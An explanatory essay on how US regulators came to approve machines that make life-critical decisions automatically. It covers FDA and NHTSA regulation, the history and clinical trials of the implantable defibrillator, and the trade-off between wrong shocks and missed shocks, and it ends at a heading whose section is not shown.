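# How regulators came to accept machines that make life-critical decisions automatically

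## Two ways of regulating machines that act alone

Some machines make life-critical decisions and act on them before any person could step in. An implantable defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's rhythm from inside the body. It automatically delivers an electric shock when it detects ventricular fibrillation, chaotic activity of the heart's main chambers that stops circulation and kills within minutes unless a shock ends it. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the portable kind that hangs on the walls of airports and schools, analyses the rhythm through pads on the chest and advises or delivers a shock. A car's airbag control module is a computer that reads crash sensors and decides whether and when to fire the airbags. The cycle from impact to deflating bag takes less than half a second.

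Two federal agencies oversee these machines in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and makers need its permission before selling the riskier ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. A carmaker can sell a car without NHTSA's permission by declaring that it meets federal standards, and the government checks afterwards. Under both systems, regulators have had to decide how often a machine may act when it shouldn't, and how often it may fail to act when it should.

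### The two errors

A machine of this kind mostly uses arithmetic to decide whether to act. It takes measurements and computes whether they match a condition its designers specified. It can fail by acting when it should not or by not acting when it should.

| | The case needs action | The case needs no action |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine acts** | Correct action (*a*) | Wrong action (*b*): a shock to a harmless rhythm, an airbag fired in a minor bump |
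| **The machine holds back** | Missed action (*c*): fibrillation left to run, an airbag that stays folded in a serious crash | Correct restraint (*d*) |

Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action in which the machine acts, or *a* / (*a* + *c*). Specificity is the share of cases needing no action in which the machine does not act, or *d* / (*b* + *d*). Neither figure is very informative alone, because a defibrillator that shocked everyone would have perfect sensitivity and one that never shocked anyone would have perfect specificity.

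Specificity matters especially when emergencies are rare. Suppose a defibrillator examines 10,000 episodes of rapid heartbeat, of which 100 are ventricular fibrillation. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, it treats 99 of the 100 emergencies. It also delivers shocks in 99 of the 9,900 episodes that didn't need one, so half of its shocks are wrong. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the wrong shocks to about ten.

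Designers can usually make one error rarer, and the other more common, by moving the threshold at which the machine acts. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a case needs action, *W* the harm of a wrong action and *M* the harm of a missed one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a missed fibrillation is 99 times as bad as a needless shock, a defibrillator should deliver a shock whenever the probability of fibrillation is above 1%.

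Regulators have less room to be that generous with airbags, because firing one can kill. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a rule on airbag design, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 5,303 front-seat occupants since 1986. It had also confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags, mostly in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived if the airbag had not fired. NHTSA inferred the number of lives saved by comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags, while its investigators confirmed the deaths case by case and had 38 more under review. Specificity can't be calculated from these figures, because they leave out the minor crashes in which the airbag rightly did not fire.

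### The FDA: approval before sale

New drugs had long needed federal approval in the United States, but until 1976 Congress left the regulation of new medical devices largely to the states. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that went on sale in 1970, did much to change that. Doctors linked it to serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Many people concluded that lawsuits alone could not manage the risks of dangerous devices, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). California had already begun to require premarket approval of devices when Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

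The Amendments created three classes of device. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves, need only general controls such as proper labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls such as performance standards. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves and pacemaker pulse generators, are those for which general and special controls cannot give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness, and which sustain life, are very important in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of injury.

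A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's strictest review, in which the maker must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* lists the evidence required: laboratory and animal tests, then clinical investigations with their protocols, complications, device failures and data on every subject. The agency may consult a panel of outside experts. The Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours, a figure from the 1990s.

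Reviewers weigh probable benefit against probable risk, so they can approve a dangerous device if the alternatives are worse. Under a related humanitarian procedure, the FDA authorised a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children using it survived. The same weighing allowed the agency to approve the ICD in 1985 without requiring that it never give a wrong shock.

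Approval covers the device as the maker described it. Any later change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement, and the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* sorts supplements by the evidence they require. A significant change in design or performance can require substantial clinical data and a full review. A significant change to components or software can go through a 180-day supplement. The original clinical data generally still apply in that case, and new preclinical testing is usually enough. Minor software changes can get an even quicker review. A maker may therefore revise the software of an approved defibrillator several times without running another clinical trial. Whether that is prudent depends on how well laboratory tests predict what the device will do inside a patient.

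Most devices never go through premarket approval. The 1976 law let devices already on the market stay there, and Congress did not want to give them a permanent advantage over new ones. It therefore allowed a new device onto the market if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. This process is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the statute. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way, many of them simple products, and gave premarket approval to 32. The shortcut is reasonable for a new surgical drape but harder to defend for riskier devices, because the review is "focused on equivalence, not safety", a phrase the Supreme Court repeated in *Riegel*.

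Small differences can also add up. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) describes chains of devices in which each is equivalent to the last, but the final one differs greatly from the original. Certain metal-on-metal hip implants reached patients without clinical studies, based on equivalence to earlier devices that had never demonstrated safety and effectiveness or that makers had discontinued. Life-saving machines such as AEDs could also reach the market through equivalence, until the FDA moved AEDs to premarket approval.

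A device with no equivalent predecessor is placed in Class III by default, however modest its risk. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification. *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023), a guide from the National Institutes of Health, explains that the De Novo reviewer judges the device's benefits and risks on their own, rather than comparing it with an existing device as in a 510(k) review. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, if the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, with special controls if the type falls in Class II, and later makers can cite the new device in their own 510(k) applications. The first applicant's evidence largely determines what its competitors will have to show. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in Class III and the maker cannot sell it.

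Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on other people's reports. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but need not report malfunctions, and doctors and patients may report if they choose. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this surveillance as "passive" and says the FDA itself has recognised that reports arrive late or incomplete, or never arrive. A device's failure to act probably escapes notice more easily than a wrong action. A patient will complain about a needless shock, but if an ICD does nothing during fibrillation, the patient dies, and the death can pass for ordinary heart disease unless somebody examines the device.

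A recall can be a correction as well as a removal, so a software update may count as one. The FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* reserves Class I for recalls where there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and Class III for products unlikely to hurt anyone. Device classes are numbered the opposite way, with Class III the riskiest, so the most serious case is a Class I recall of a Class III device. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all begun voluntarily by manufacturers. The FDA can order a recall but rarely does. Its officials told GAO that in certain recalls they cannot require a company to follow the agency's recommendations for carrying out the recall.

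### NHTSA: self-certification and recall

Congress chose to regulate cars through standards, without requiring permits. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which NHTSA administers, a safety standard sets a minimum level of performance. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023) requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms".

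In 1972 a federal appeals court interpreted the word "objective" strictly in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (text on Justia). Chrysler, Ford and other companies had challenged an early version of Standard 208, the rule on protecting occupants in a crash, which would in practice have pushed them towards airbags. The judges agreed that NHTSA could force the industry to develop devices that did not yet exist. But they held that an objective test had to give identical results under identical conditions, and that the results had to come from instruments rather than anyone's opinion.

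The agency's crash-test dummy failed on that count. Its specifications allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and they also let the chest and skull vary. NHTSA had admitted the gaps and defended the dummy as the best available. The court rejected the dummy and told the agency to postpone the requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy. Judge William Miller, dissenting in part, objected that this indefinitely delayed a device that promised to reduce deaths. He thought NHTSA could have made the carmakers help develop the test.

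The FDA and NHTSA differ more deeply in how they evaluate a product than in when they check it. FDA reviewers can judge benefit and risk from imperfect evidence, while NHTSA can require only what two laboratories would measure in the same way. NHTSA's standards therefore concern outcomes, such as the forces on a dummy in a prescribed crash. A carmaker may meet them "by any system of hardware it chooses", and is largely free to decide how the control module reaches its decision.

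Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the maker must also certify each vehicle on delivery to the distributor or dealer and fix a permanent label to it. It may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false. SEMA, a trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, tells its members that engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulation may support a certificate, and that crash-testing a car is not required. NHTSA has confirmed in a notice of interpretation that its official test procedures apply to its own checks, and that makers need not build vehicles that those procedures can test. The notice reversed what the agency had told Google in 2016.

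NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, from the agency's Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance, explains how the checks work. Each year the office selects vehicles, buys them from ordinary dealers so that they match what the public gets, and pays independent laboratories to test them. After an apparent failure, the maker can examine the car, review the data and question the laboratory's staff. If the failure stands, the office presses for a recall, and NHTSA can then hold a public hearing and issue a final decision of noncompliance. The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' group, considers "self-certification" a misleading name for a system in which the government tests cars and makers must report problems. The objection is partly fair, but the government tests only a limited number of models, and only after they are on sale.

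A car can pass every test and still be dangerous, so the Act covers safety defects as well as breaches of a standard. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they are manufactured (Congressional Research Service, 2020), but it may order or encourage a recall. When an airbag's firing logic has a fault that no standard test would expose, the agency relies mainly on its power to investigate defects.

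Lawsuits are another check, and they affect the two industries very differently. Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its catheters burst in his coronary artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that premarket approval barred his claims under state law, because the FDA had already reviewed that specific device for safety. It left open suits alleging that a maker had broken the federal requirements. In an earlier case, the Court had refused the same protection to a device with only 510(k) clearance. Congress wrote the opposite rule for cars into the U.S. Code, under which compliance with a standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". An ICD maker must therefore pass a demanding review before sale but then has considerable protection from lawsuits, while a carmaker has neither the review nor the protection.

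European countries do examine cars in advance, through type approval. A national authority approves each model based on tests of sample vehicles, and the maker then certifies that the cars it builds match the approved type.

The ICD, the AED and the airbag also differ in how much time and information they have. Only the AED is designed to have a person present. That person attaches the pads and, on many models, presses the shock button, but can seldom read a heart trace well enough to override the device's decision.

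| | ICD | AED | Airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available to decide** | Seconds | Seconds, once someone has attached the pads | A few hundredths of a second |
| **Information used** | Electrical signals from inside the body | Electrical signals through pads on the chest | Deceleration and, in newer cars, who is in the seat |
| **Who checks the algorithm before sale** | The maker, then the FDA through premarket approval | The maker, then the FDA, at first through 510(k) and now through premarket approval | The maker |
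| **Cost of acting wrongly** | A painful shock, often to a conscious patient | A needless shock to someone who collapsed for another reason | Injury or death for a person too close to the bag |
| **Cost of failing to act** | Death within minutes | Death within minutes, unless another defibrillator is at hand | The occupant may hit the wheel, dashboard or windscreen |

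## The implantable defibrillator: approval in 1985 and the correction of wrong shocks

Michel Mirowski, a Polish-born cardiologist, conceived the ICD after Harry Heller, his former chief at a hospital in Israel, died in 1966. Heller had suffered repeated attacks of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's main chambers and can turn into fibrillation. Hospitals could already stop such rhythms with external defibrillators, but about two-thirds of sudden deaths happened outside hospital, according to research cited in *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985).

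Mirowski moved to Sinai Hospital in Baltimore in 1968. The next year he and a colleague, Morton Mower, built a crude automatic defibrillator and tried it on a dog. A catheter measured the pressure inside the right ventricle, and after six seconds without measurable pressure the machine began charging to deliver a shock. This design was weak because a broken sensor and a stopped heart both give a reading of zero. The two men later dropped the sensor as unreliable. Journals rejected their paper before one published it in 1970.

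### The case against a standby defibrillator

Their most formidable critic was Bernard Lown, who had introduced the direct-current defibrillator that hospitals used. Lown and Axelrod (1972) attacked the idea in an editorial, *Implanted standby defibrillators*. As Klein and Nisam (2015) recount in *Michel Mirowski and the beginning of a new era*, Lown doubted that an electrical pulse designed for use on the chest would work from inside the heart, and feared that it would damage the muscle. He also doubted that a machine could recognise fibrillation reliably. The device might sit idle for years and then have to work at the first attempt. To check that it would, doctors had to put the patient into fibrillation deliberately, which Lown considered ethically troubling.

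Lown's main argument was that doctors had no precise way to tell which patients would fibrillate, so he saw little justification for "burdening a large group in order to possibly save very few". Suppose that 1,000 people have chest surgery to receive the device, and that 50 of them would otherwise die of fibrillation within a year. If the surgery kills 2% of the patients, 20 people die before the device has saved anyone, and most of the survivors carry a machine that can only hurt them that year. Lown called the implanted defibrillator "an imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application" and thought that drugs and coronary care units were a better use of the money.

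Arthur Moss, a cardiologist in Rochester, New York, wrote to defend the inventors, asking whether Lown was clairvoyant about the uses of someone else's research. Mirowski and Mower had proposed the device only for selected patients at high risk, which partly answered the objection that it would burden a large group. Within a decade, experiments had largely settled Lown's technical doubts. His question about who should have the device was harder, and researchers were still running large trials to answer it more than thirty years later.

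Industry was sceptical too. Medtronic, a well-known pacemaker company, wrote to Mirowski that the technical obstacles were "quite severe" and that its sales estimates were unpromising. In 1972 he found a partner in Stephen Heilman, a physician and engineer who owned a small equipment company called Medrad. Heilman hired a young electrical engineer, Alois Langer, who devised a way to recognise fibrillation from the heart's electrical signal.

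### From dogs to patients

Mirowski's group first showed that a shock from inside the heart needed little energy. In 1971 and 1972 they tested a catheter on 11 patients whose hearts were fibrillating during bypass surgery. One to three shocks of 5 to 15 joules restored a rhythm in nine. By 1975 they had a defibrillator small enough to implant completely in a dog. In five anaesthetised dogs it ended 17 of 18 episodes of fibrillation. They then tested it in three awake dogs, four to nine months after implantation.

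Mirowski's group filmed a dog collapsing and getting up again, and showed the film at cardiology congresses. Some in the audience accused him of training the dog to fall over. He persuaded them otherwise by adding a trace of the dog's heart rhythm to the film.

On 4 February 1980 the surgeon Levi Watkins implanted the first device in a patient, a 57-year-old woman, at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The FDA and the hospital's review board had given permission. The device weighed 250 grams and sat in the abdomen, and surgeons had to open the chest to connect it. Doctors could not adjust its settings. It was "committed", meaning that once it began the sequence leading to a shock, it would deliver the shock even if the heart recovered first.

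The early entry rules required patients to have survived at least two cardiac arrests not explained by a new heart attack, and to have had a dangerous heart rhythm recorded despite drug treatment. These patients had a high chance of another arrest, so the burden that worried Lown fell on people with much to gain.

Wrong shocks appeared almost at once. In an early series of patients, Mirowski, Mower and Reid reported that the defibrillator had corrected eight spontaneous attacks and 14 of 17 that doctors had induced. They listed "spurious discharges" among the problems they had found and fixed. Wrong shocks were still occurring after four years of clinical use, when the FDA was reviewing the device.

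### The evidence before the FDA

The FDA received the application on 26 September 1983 and approved it on 4 October 1985, according to a copy of the approval record, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (Non-Crt)*. The record lists two groups of patients. The first had survived at least one cardiac arrest, presumably caused by a dangerous ventricular rhythm and not associated with a fresh heart attack. The second had recurrent ventricular arrhythmias, and doctors could still induce a dangerous rhythm in them despite drug treatment. The record lists no clinical results, so the papers doctors published at the time are the best guide to what the agency knew.

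More than 300 patients had received the device by May 1984, and about 400 by the time of approval. None had taken part in a randomised trial. Mirowski's group had analysed the first 52 patients, of whom 22.9% died within a year, and estimated that 48% would have died without the device. In a second analysis, summarised by King-Rankine and colleagues, Watkins's group followed 65 patients. Among the 37 who received only the defibrillator, one-year survival was 75%, against an estimated 45% without it. Among the other 28, who had heart surgery at the same time, it was 95%, against an estimated 80%.

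The lower survival figure in each pair is an estimate, which the published graph labels "hypothetical survival". Researchers usually draw such a curve by counting a patient as dead from the first time the device rescued them outside hospital. This method assumes that every such shock prevented a death. However, some attacks of ventricular tachycardia end without treatment, and doctors sometimes mistake a harmless rhythm that received a shock for a lethal one. Both errors inflate the estimated benefit.

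Doctors often could not tell whether a shock had been needed. The external monitor for the second-generation device showed how many shocks it had given and how long it took to charge, but not the heart rhythms that triggered the shocks. At Stanford, 37 of 68 patients received a total of 463 shocks over an average of about nine months, and their doctors could not determine the precise reason for most of them. The FDA is therefore unlikely to have had a reliable figure for the device's specificity in daily life.

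The agency's regulation on evidence, which dates from 1978, probably explains why it approved the device anyway. Under the text that the FDA (2012) published, effectiveness should normally rest on well-controlled investigations, but these can use a "historical control", a comparison with the known course of the disease in similar patients. The regulation gives diseases with "high and predictable mortality" as an example of where this is suitable. It also lets the agency rely on studies without matched controls, and on well-documented case histories, if the agency judges them sufficient. The regulation doesn't mention the ICD, so its role in the 1985 decision is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

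It also helped that ventricular fibrillation almost never stops by itself. When doctors induced it in the operating room and the device ended it seconds later, they did not need a control group to know that the device had caused the recovery. King-Rankine and colleagues describe such a test in a 60-year-old man whose arrhythmia had resisted every available drug as well as surgery. The device recognised the rhythm, charged in a total of 13 seconds and restored a normal beat with a 27-joule shock. Over the following six months it stopped nine spontaneous attacks.

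These tests proved that the device could end fibrillation, but not that it helped patients live longer, which also depends on surgical deaths, wrong shocks and deaths from other causes. Approval on this evidence was reasonable for people who had already survived a cardiac arrest and had no drugs left to try. It would have been much too weak to justify implanting the device in people who had never had an arrest.

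### How the device recognises a lethal rhythm

The first ICD relied on Langer's method, the probability density function, which measures the fraction of time the heart's electrical signal spends near its baseline. In a normal rhythm, each beat produces a few sharp deflections, and then the signal stays flat until the next beat. In fibrillation, the signal swings up and down continuously and crosses the baseline only briefly.

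The detector estimates the fraction of time the signal spends within a small distance *e* of its baseline. If a resting heart beats once a second and each beat deflects the signal for 0.3 seconds, the signal is near the baseline about 70% of the time. Fibrillation resembles a rough wave. For a smooth wave of height *A*, the fraction is (2/π) × arcsin(*e*/*A*), or about 6% when *e* is a tenth of *A*. A threshold between 6% and 70% would separate these two cases easily.

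Other rhythms are harder to tell apart. When the heart races during exercise, the flat stretches of the trace between beats are shorter, and disease or drugs can widen each deflection. The signal then spends less time near the baseline, even though the rhythm is harmless.

Papers and patents from the inventors' circle suggest that defibrillators used the probability density function before the second-generation device was introduced in 1982, although some later histories say that device was the first to use it. Langer, Heilman and colleagues describe the method in a patent for detecting fibrillation, and Klein and Nisam date it to the work that preceded the dog implants of 1975. King-Rankine and colleagues, who implanted the second-generation device, say its new feature was an extra lead for counting the heart rate. That device delivered a shock only if the signal met both the rate test and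 the baseline test.

Requiring a heart rhythm to pass two tests before the device delivers a shock reduces wrong shocks but increases missed ones. Suppose one test wrongly passes 5% of harmless episodes and the other wrongly passes 10%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of harmless episodes pass both. But if the tests catch 98% and 99% of lethal episodes, requiring both catches only about 97%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a fast atrial rhythm with wide beats can pass both tests, so requiring both prevents fewer wrong shocks than in this example.

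Manufacturers later abandoned the probability density function, and rate counting became the core of detection. The device times the interval between beats, and an interval of 300 ms corresponds to 200 beats a minute. One common setting treats intervals shorter than 320 ms as fast and declares fibrillation when 18 of the last 24 were fast. If the heart suddenly speeds up to a steady 200 beats a minute, detection takes 5.4 seconds. With a requirement of 30 out of 40, it would take 9 seconds. The device must then charge before it can deliver a shock.

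The counter tolerates a few long intervals because fibrillation produces signals of uneven size. If the device misses a small signal, it records two 240 ms intervals as one of 480 ms. If the counter required 18 short intervals in a row, each missed signal would reset it to zero, and the device might never shock a dying patient.

A defibrillator that measures only heart rate can't distinguish a lethal rhythm from a harmless one of the same speed. A young patient running for a bus can reach 180 beats a minute, and so can someone with atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically and pass some of their impulses to the lower chambers. King-Rankine and colleagues were already warning doctors to consider the patient's natural maximum heart rate when choosing the rate setting. From the early 1990s manufacturers added further checks, which doctors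 can switch on for each patient.

| Check | What the device measures | What suggests a harmless rhythm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Onset** | How abruptly the intervals shorten | A gradual rise in rate, as in exercise | A dangerous rhythm can begin while the heart is already fast |
| **Regularity** | How much successive intervals differ | Irregular beats, as in atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation looks more regular at high rates, and some ventricular tachycardia is irregular |
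| **Waveform shape** | How closely each beat matches a stored normal beat | A close match, because the impulse has taken its usual path | A harmless fast rhythm can change the shape of the beat |
| **Upper and lower chambers** | The rate in each, using a second lead | Upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones | The lead may miss atrial signals, or the patient may have two arrhythmias at once |

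A device using these checks would withhold treatment for a rhythm of 170 beats a minute if the intervals had shortened gradually, from 600 ms to 350 ms over two minutes, and the beats matched the stored shape. If the intervals had dropped from 800 ms to 350 ms within one beat and the shape had changed, the device would classify the rhythm as ventricular tachycardia and treat it. Above a cut-off rate that the doctor sets, most devices skip the checks because a patient in fibrillation needs treatment immediately.

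Devices of the 1990s could also respond with something milder than a shock. Antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small electrical pulses slightly faster than the arrhythmia, often ends ventricular tachycardia without pain. Doctors call both pacing and shocks "therapy", so a count of wrong therapies includes many that the patient never felt.

### The trials that came after approval

MADIT, the first randomised trial to test whether the ICD prolonged life, reported its results eleven years after approval. Moss led the trial, which enrolled 196 patients who had not necessarily had a cardiac arrest. *Improved survival with an implanted cardioverter defibrillator* reports that they had previously had a heart attack, had short runs of ventricular tachycardia without symptoms, and had a weak left ventricle that pumped out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. Doctors also had to be able to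 induce a dangerous rhythm that the drug procainamide did not suppress. Over an average of 27 months, 15 of the 95 patients with an ICD died, compared with 39 of the 101 who received conventional treatment.

In 1996 the FDA's medical bulletin reported that the agency had widened the device's approved use only six days after receiving the application. The trial was small, and more patients in the ICD group were taking beta-blockers, which also protect the heart. The investigators found no evidence that this explained the difference in deaths, but with 54 deaths they had limited power to detect such an effect.

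The AVID trial, published in 1997, finally tested the ICD in the kind of patient for whom the FDA had approved it in 1985. Its investigators randomly assigned 1,016 people who had survived fibrillation or a severe attack of ventricular tachycardia to an ICD or to drugs, mostly amiodarone. They stopped the trial early because the ICD was clearly better. Survival was 89.3% with the device and 82.3% with drugs at one year, and 75.4% and 64.1% at three years. *Causes of Death in the AVID Trial* (1999) reports that the ICD reduced deaths from arrhythmia and had little or no effect on other cardiac deaths, as one would expect if the shocks were responsible for the better survival.

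VUMC News' *NIH study halted early due to defibrillator's effectiveness* reports that about half of the cardiologists polled before the trial expected drugs to do better. The historical comparisons of the 1980s had not convinced them. AVID vindicated the FDA's decision but showed a far smaller benefit than those comparisons had. Mirowski's group had estimated that the ICD reduced deaths in the first year from 48% to 23%, a drop of 25 percentage points. In AVID the drop was about seven points, from about 18% to 11%. The patients differed, since AVID did not require that drugs had already failed, and general care for heart disease had improved.

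SCD-HeFT, published in 2005, was the largest of the three trials. It enrolled 2,521 people with moderate heart failure and a weak left ventricle, most of whom had never had a dangerous rhythm. Each received amiodarone, a placebo, or an ICD. According to a draft coverage memo from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the ICD had a single lead and could only give shocks.

| Trial | Patients | Average or median follow-up | Deaths with ICD | Deaths in comparison group |
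|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MADIT (1996)** | 196, with an earlier heart attack and an inducible arrhythmia | 27 months | 16% | 39% with conventional treatment |
| **AVID (1997)** | 1,016 survivors of a dangerous arrhythmia | 18 months | 16% | 24% with drugs |
| **SCD-HeFT (2005)** | 2,521 with heart failure | 46 months | 22% | 29% with placebo, 28% with amiodarone |

In SCD-HeFT, the ICD lowered the risk of death by 23% relative to placebo. The absolute difference at five years was 7.2 percentage points, so about 14 people had to receive an ICD for one more to be alive. The other 13 carried the device and its risks without living longer because of it during those five years. Lown had correctly foreseen that many patients would bear the burden for the benefit of a few, but he underestimated how willing doctors would be to accept that burden for the lives saved.

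Other trials identified people who should not have the device. *The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a Canadian review, notes that patients gained nothing when doctors implanted an ICD immediately after a heart attack or routinely during bypass surgery. The FDA's advisers also had to consider which patients should receive a defibrillator when the manufacturer CPI deleted a drug therapy requirement from the proposed uses of one. Medtech Insight, a trade publication, reported that the panel member Michael Domanski agreed with the deletion because the value of drug testing in such patients was "not demonstrated". He also wanted the labelling to define the patients more carefully, since doctors can induce dangerous rhythms even in people who should not have an ICD.

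According to CMS's *Implantable Defibrillators*, Medicare began covering the devices on limited terms in 1986 and expanded coverage in 1991, 1999 and 2003 as the evidence grew. After the SCD-HeFT trial, the agency judged the evidence adequate for many patients with heart failure.

### How common wrong shocks were

The same trials gave the first reliable counts of inappropriate shocks, because devices could by then store the electrical signals from before each shock. Jeanne Poole and colleagues examined the records of 811 SCD-HeFT patients in 2008. Over nearly four years, 269 of them received at least one shock, and 141, or 17% of all the patients, received at least one inappropriate shock.

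MADIT-II, a 2002 trial in patients who had previously had a heart attack, had similar results. James Daubert and colleagues found that 11.5% of its ICD patients received an inappropriate shock, and that almost a third of all shock episodes were inappropriate. Atrial fibrillation caused 44% of the inappropriate episodes, and other fast rhythms from above the ventricles caused 36%. In the remaining 20%, the device misinterpreted the signal, for example by counting one beat twice or by counting electrical noise from a fractured lead as heartbeats.

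Patients are usually awake when they receive a wrong shock, whereas fibrillation usually makes them unconscious before the shock arrives. The Cleveland patient compared even a justified shock to something suddenly striking him in the chest. Wrong shocks can also come in series, because the harmless rhythm often continues and the device fires again. Some patients become anxious or depressed, or avoid exercise for fear of setting the device off. Occasionally a shock causes the kind of arrhythmia that the device is meant to stop.

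Poole and colleagues also found that patients who had received an inappropriate shock were about twice as likely to die as those who hadn't. Researchers still disagree about why. A shock might injure heart muscle that is already weak. Or it may be a marker of worse disease, because atrial fibrillation, the most common trigger of inappropriate shocks, is more frequent in people whose hearts are failing.

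ALTITUDE, a large study of remotely monitored patients, helped separate the two explanations. It found higher mortality after shocks for atrial fibrillation, but no increase after shocks caused by electrical noise or an ordinary fast heartbeat. If the current did most of the damage, shocks triggered by noise should have been just as harmful. The result suggests that the underlying disease explains most of the link between shocks and death, though it doesn't rule out some harm from the shocks.

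### MADIT-RIT: waiting longer before acting

For years manufacturers had tried to reduce wrong therapies with more sophisticated checks. MADIT-RIT tested whether doctors could reduce them by setting existing devices to act more slowly. The manufacturer Boston Scientific funded the trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012. The 1,500 patients, enrolled at 98 hospitals, had ICDs as a precaution and had never had a sustained dangerous arrhythmia. Each group had the same devices with different settings.

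| Setting | Slower zone | Faster zones |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | Treat at 170–199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds | Treat at 200 or above after 1 second |
| **High-rate** | Record at 170–199 but do not treat | Treat at 200 or above after 2.5 seconds |
| **Delayed** | Treat at 170–199 after 60 seconds | Treat at 200–249 after 12 seconds, and at 250 or above after 2.5 seconds |

These delays began only after the device had detected a run of fast beats, typically eight out of ten. At 200 beats a minute, detection takes at least 2.4 seconds, so treatment could start after about three and a half seconds with the conventional setting and after more than fourteen with the delayed setting.

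Moss and colleagues chose the first inappropriate therapy, whether pacing or a shock, as their main outcome. They followed patients for an average of 1.4 years.

| Outcome | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any inappropriate therapy** | 105 (20%) | 21 (4%) | 26 (5%) |
| **Inappropriate shock** | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| **Any appropriate therapy** | 22% | 9% | 6% |
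| **Deaths** | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Both new settings reduced the risk of a first inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters. The difference in shocks was much smaller, because most of the inappropriate therapies were pacing. Patients with the high-rate setting had a 55% lower risk of death than those with the conventional setting. The reduction with the delayed setting was 44%, but this was not quite statistically significant. Fainting was about equally common in all three groups.

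Appropriate therapies (those given for a genuine ventricular arrhythmia) fell almost as sharply as inappropriate ones, but deaths did not rise. Many of these arrhythmias would have ended within seconds without treatment. Under the conventional setting, the device treated them anyway, and doctors recorded each treatment as a success.

This makes an ICD's sensitivity harder to calculate. A device that treats every ventricular tachycardia has perfect sensitivity if every such arrhythmia counts as needing treatment, but many of those treatments were wrong if only arrhythmias that would otherwise have harmed the patient count. MADIT-RIT also weakens the survival estimates of the early 1980s, to the extent that they were based on counting every rescue as a death prevented.

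Waiting helps because a harmless or short-lived arrhythmia often slows or stops during the delay, while a life-threatening one tends to persist. Raising the rate threshold to 200 beats per minute excludes most rhythms caused by exercise and much atrial fibrillation, since these seldom drive the ventricles that fast.

The lower death rate is harder to explain. Only 71 patients died, and mortality was not the trial's main outcome, so chance could have exaggerated the difference. If the difference was real, less unnecessary pacing may explain it, since pacing can speed up an arrhythmia as well as end it. Later trials partly support the findings. ADVANCE III, published in 2013, compared the 30-of-40 counter with the 18-of-24 counter in 1,902 patients. The longer count reduced therapies by 37% but did not significantly change mortality. There is therefore strong evidence that waiting reduces wrong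 therapies, but weaker evidence that it improves survival.

Delaying a shock can also be dangerous. A patient who would have stayed conscious may faint before the shock arrives, perhaps while driving. A ventricular tachycardia of 185 beats a minute gets no treatment under the high-rate setting, although it can be fatal in a weak heart. Fibrillation signals can also shrink as the heart runs out of oxygen, which makes them harder to count. In 2017 Anna Margrethe Thøgersen and colleagues described patients whose ICDs had failed to treat life-threatening arrhythmias. They attributed the failures partly to doctors applying settings from one manufacturer's trials to another manufacturer's devices, which count beats differently.

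Trials of this size would probably miss such failures. MADIT-RIT's patients had never had a sustained arrhythmia, so relatively few needed a shock during the study, and its results are less certain to apply to survivors of cardiac arrest. In 2015 four international heart rhythm societies nevertheless recommended longer detection times, of at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals, for ICD patients generally. For people with a precautionary ICD, they recommended starting treatment at a heart rate of 185 to 200 beats a minute.

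The correction came 27 years after the first approval, and doctors could make it on devices already implanted by changing settings that the FDA had approved as adjustable. The agency had established in its review that an ICD could end fibrillation, but finding the best moment for the device to act required thousands of patients, stored recordings of their heartbeats and a manufacturer willing to pay for a trial that might show its usual settings to be poor.

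### Wrong shocks in newer devices

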